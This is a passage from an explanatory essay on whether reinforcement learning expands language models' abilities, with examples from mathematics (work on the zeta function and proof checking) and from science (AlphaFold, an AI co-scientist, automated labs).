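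Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already had. They often test this by letting a model try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Training might raise its success rate to 80%, which makes it far more useful, but the base model could already find the solution.

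DeepSeekMath, a 2024 report on an open mathematical model, found that reinforcement learning made right answers more common but did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve at least once. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models solved more problems than their trained versions when both had enough attempts. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the same year that much longer training let a small model solve some problems that its base model never solved. Some of the base models' success may also be luck, because an attempt can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

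The distinction is less sharp for long problems. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in ten billion. If training on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90%, that chance becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody would ever have seen it produce the whole proof.

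### New results about the zeta function

A 2026 result shows how a model can combine inherited knowledge with tests of its own. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which for suitable inputs s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to other inputs, including complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He proposed that, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. Mathematicians cared about this proposal, the Riemann hypothesis, because the function is closely connected with the prime numbers, as Scientific American explains.

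Anthropic had an unreleased version of its model Claude work on the hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told it to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical decisions to the model. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on separate tasks. They wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks, including comparisons with zeros of the zeta function that mathematicians had already calculated. Over the two sessions, the model wrote 31 million tokens and found a new lower bound in the theory of the zeta function, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

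The model had learned the relevant mathematics from people, and other people had found the known zeros. But nobody told it which of its hundreds of ideas were wrong. It identified those partly by calculating, much as Berengario used his probe to check for errors.

Calculation can disprove a mathematical idea but usually can't prove one. For example, every count so far has found fewer primes below a given number than a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count exceeds the prediction infinitely often, at numbers too large for direct counting to reach. Mathematicians therefore need a proof, and software can check every step of a formal one. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

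A proof checker can't measure how original a proof is. 张 quotes Mullainathan on a different result, from May 2026, when AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions, but added that the system had combined ideas already in the literature.

### Outside mathematics

Sutton's answer to such results is that mathematics comes with its own rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. VentureBeat's list of results from the same ten days in November includes both the verified proof and a "candidate framework" for a quantum theory of gravity. A proof checker could confirm that the framework's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but only observations can show whether gravity behaves that way.

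Some empirical discoveries count against a strict version of Sutton's view. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured, without carrying out any experiments itself. In a 2020 competition, it predicted structures that the organisers had not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. However, it learned from measurements in a standard form, which are much closer to a ship's temperature log than to ordinary writing.

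In a 2025 case, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on a language model, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading suggestion was that they take tails from a variety of viruses and use them to enter new hosts. Penadés's laboratory had reached the same conclusion after years of work but had not yet published it. However, the system had read an earlier paper by the same group about how such DNA steals viral tails, so its answer was a smaller step than it first appeared. The laboratory also provided the evidence that the answer was right.

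Some research groups are trying to connect the two halves of this process. 张 describes automated systems in which AI plans experiments, robots carry them out and the results shape the next hypothesis. Such a system would learn from the consequences of its own actions, as Sutton wants, although it might begin with what people have written. It would still get answers much more slowly than a system that works on proofs. Software can often check a formal proof in minutes, but an experiment on slow poisoning from bitter cassava would have to run until the poisoning appeared.
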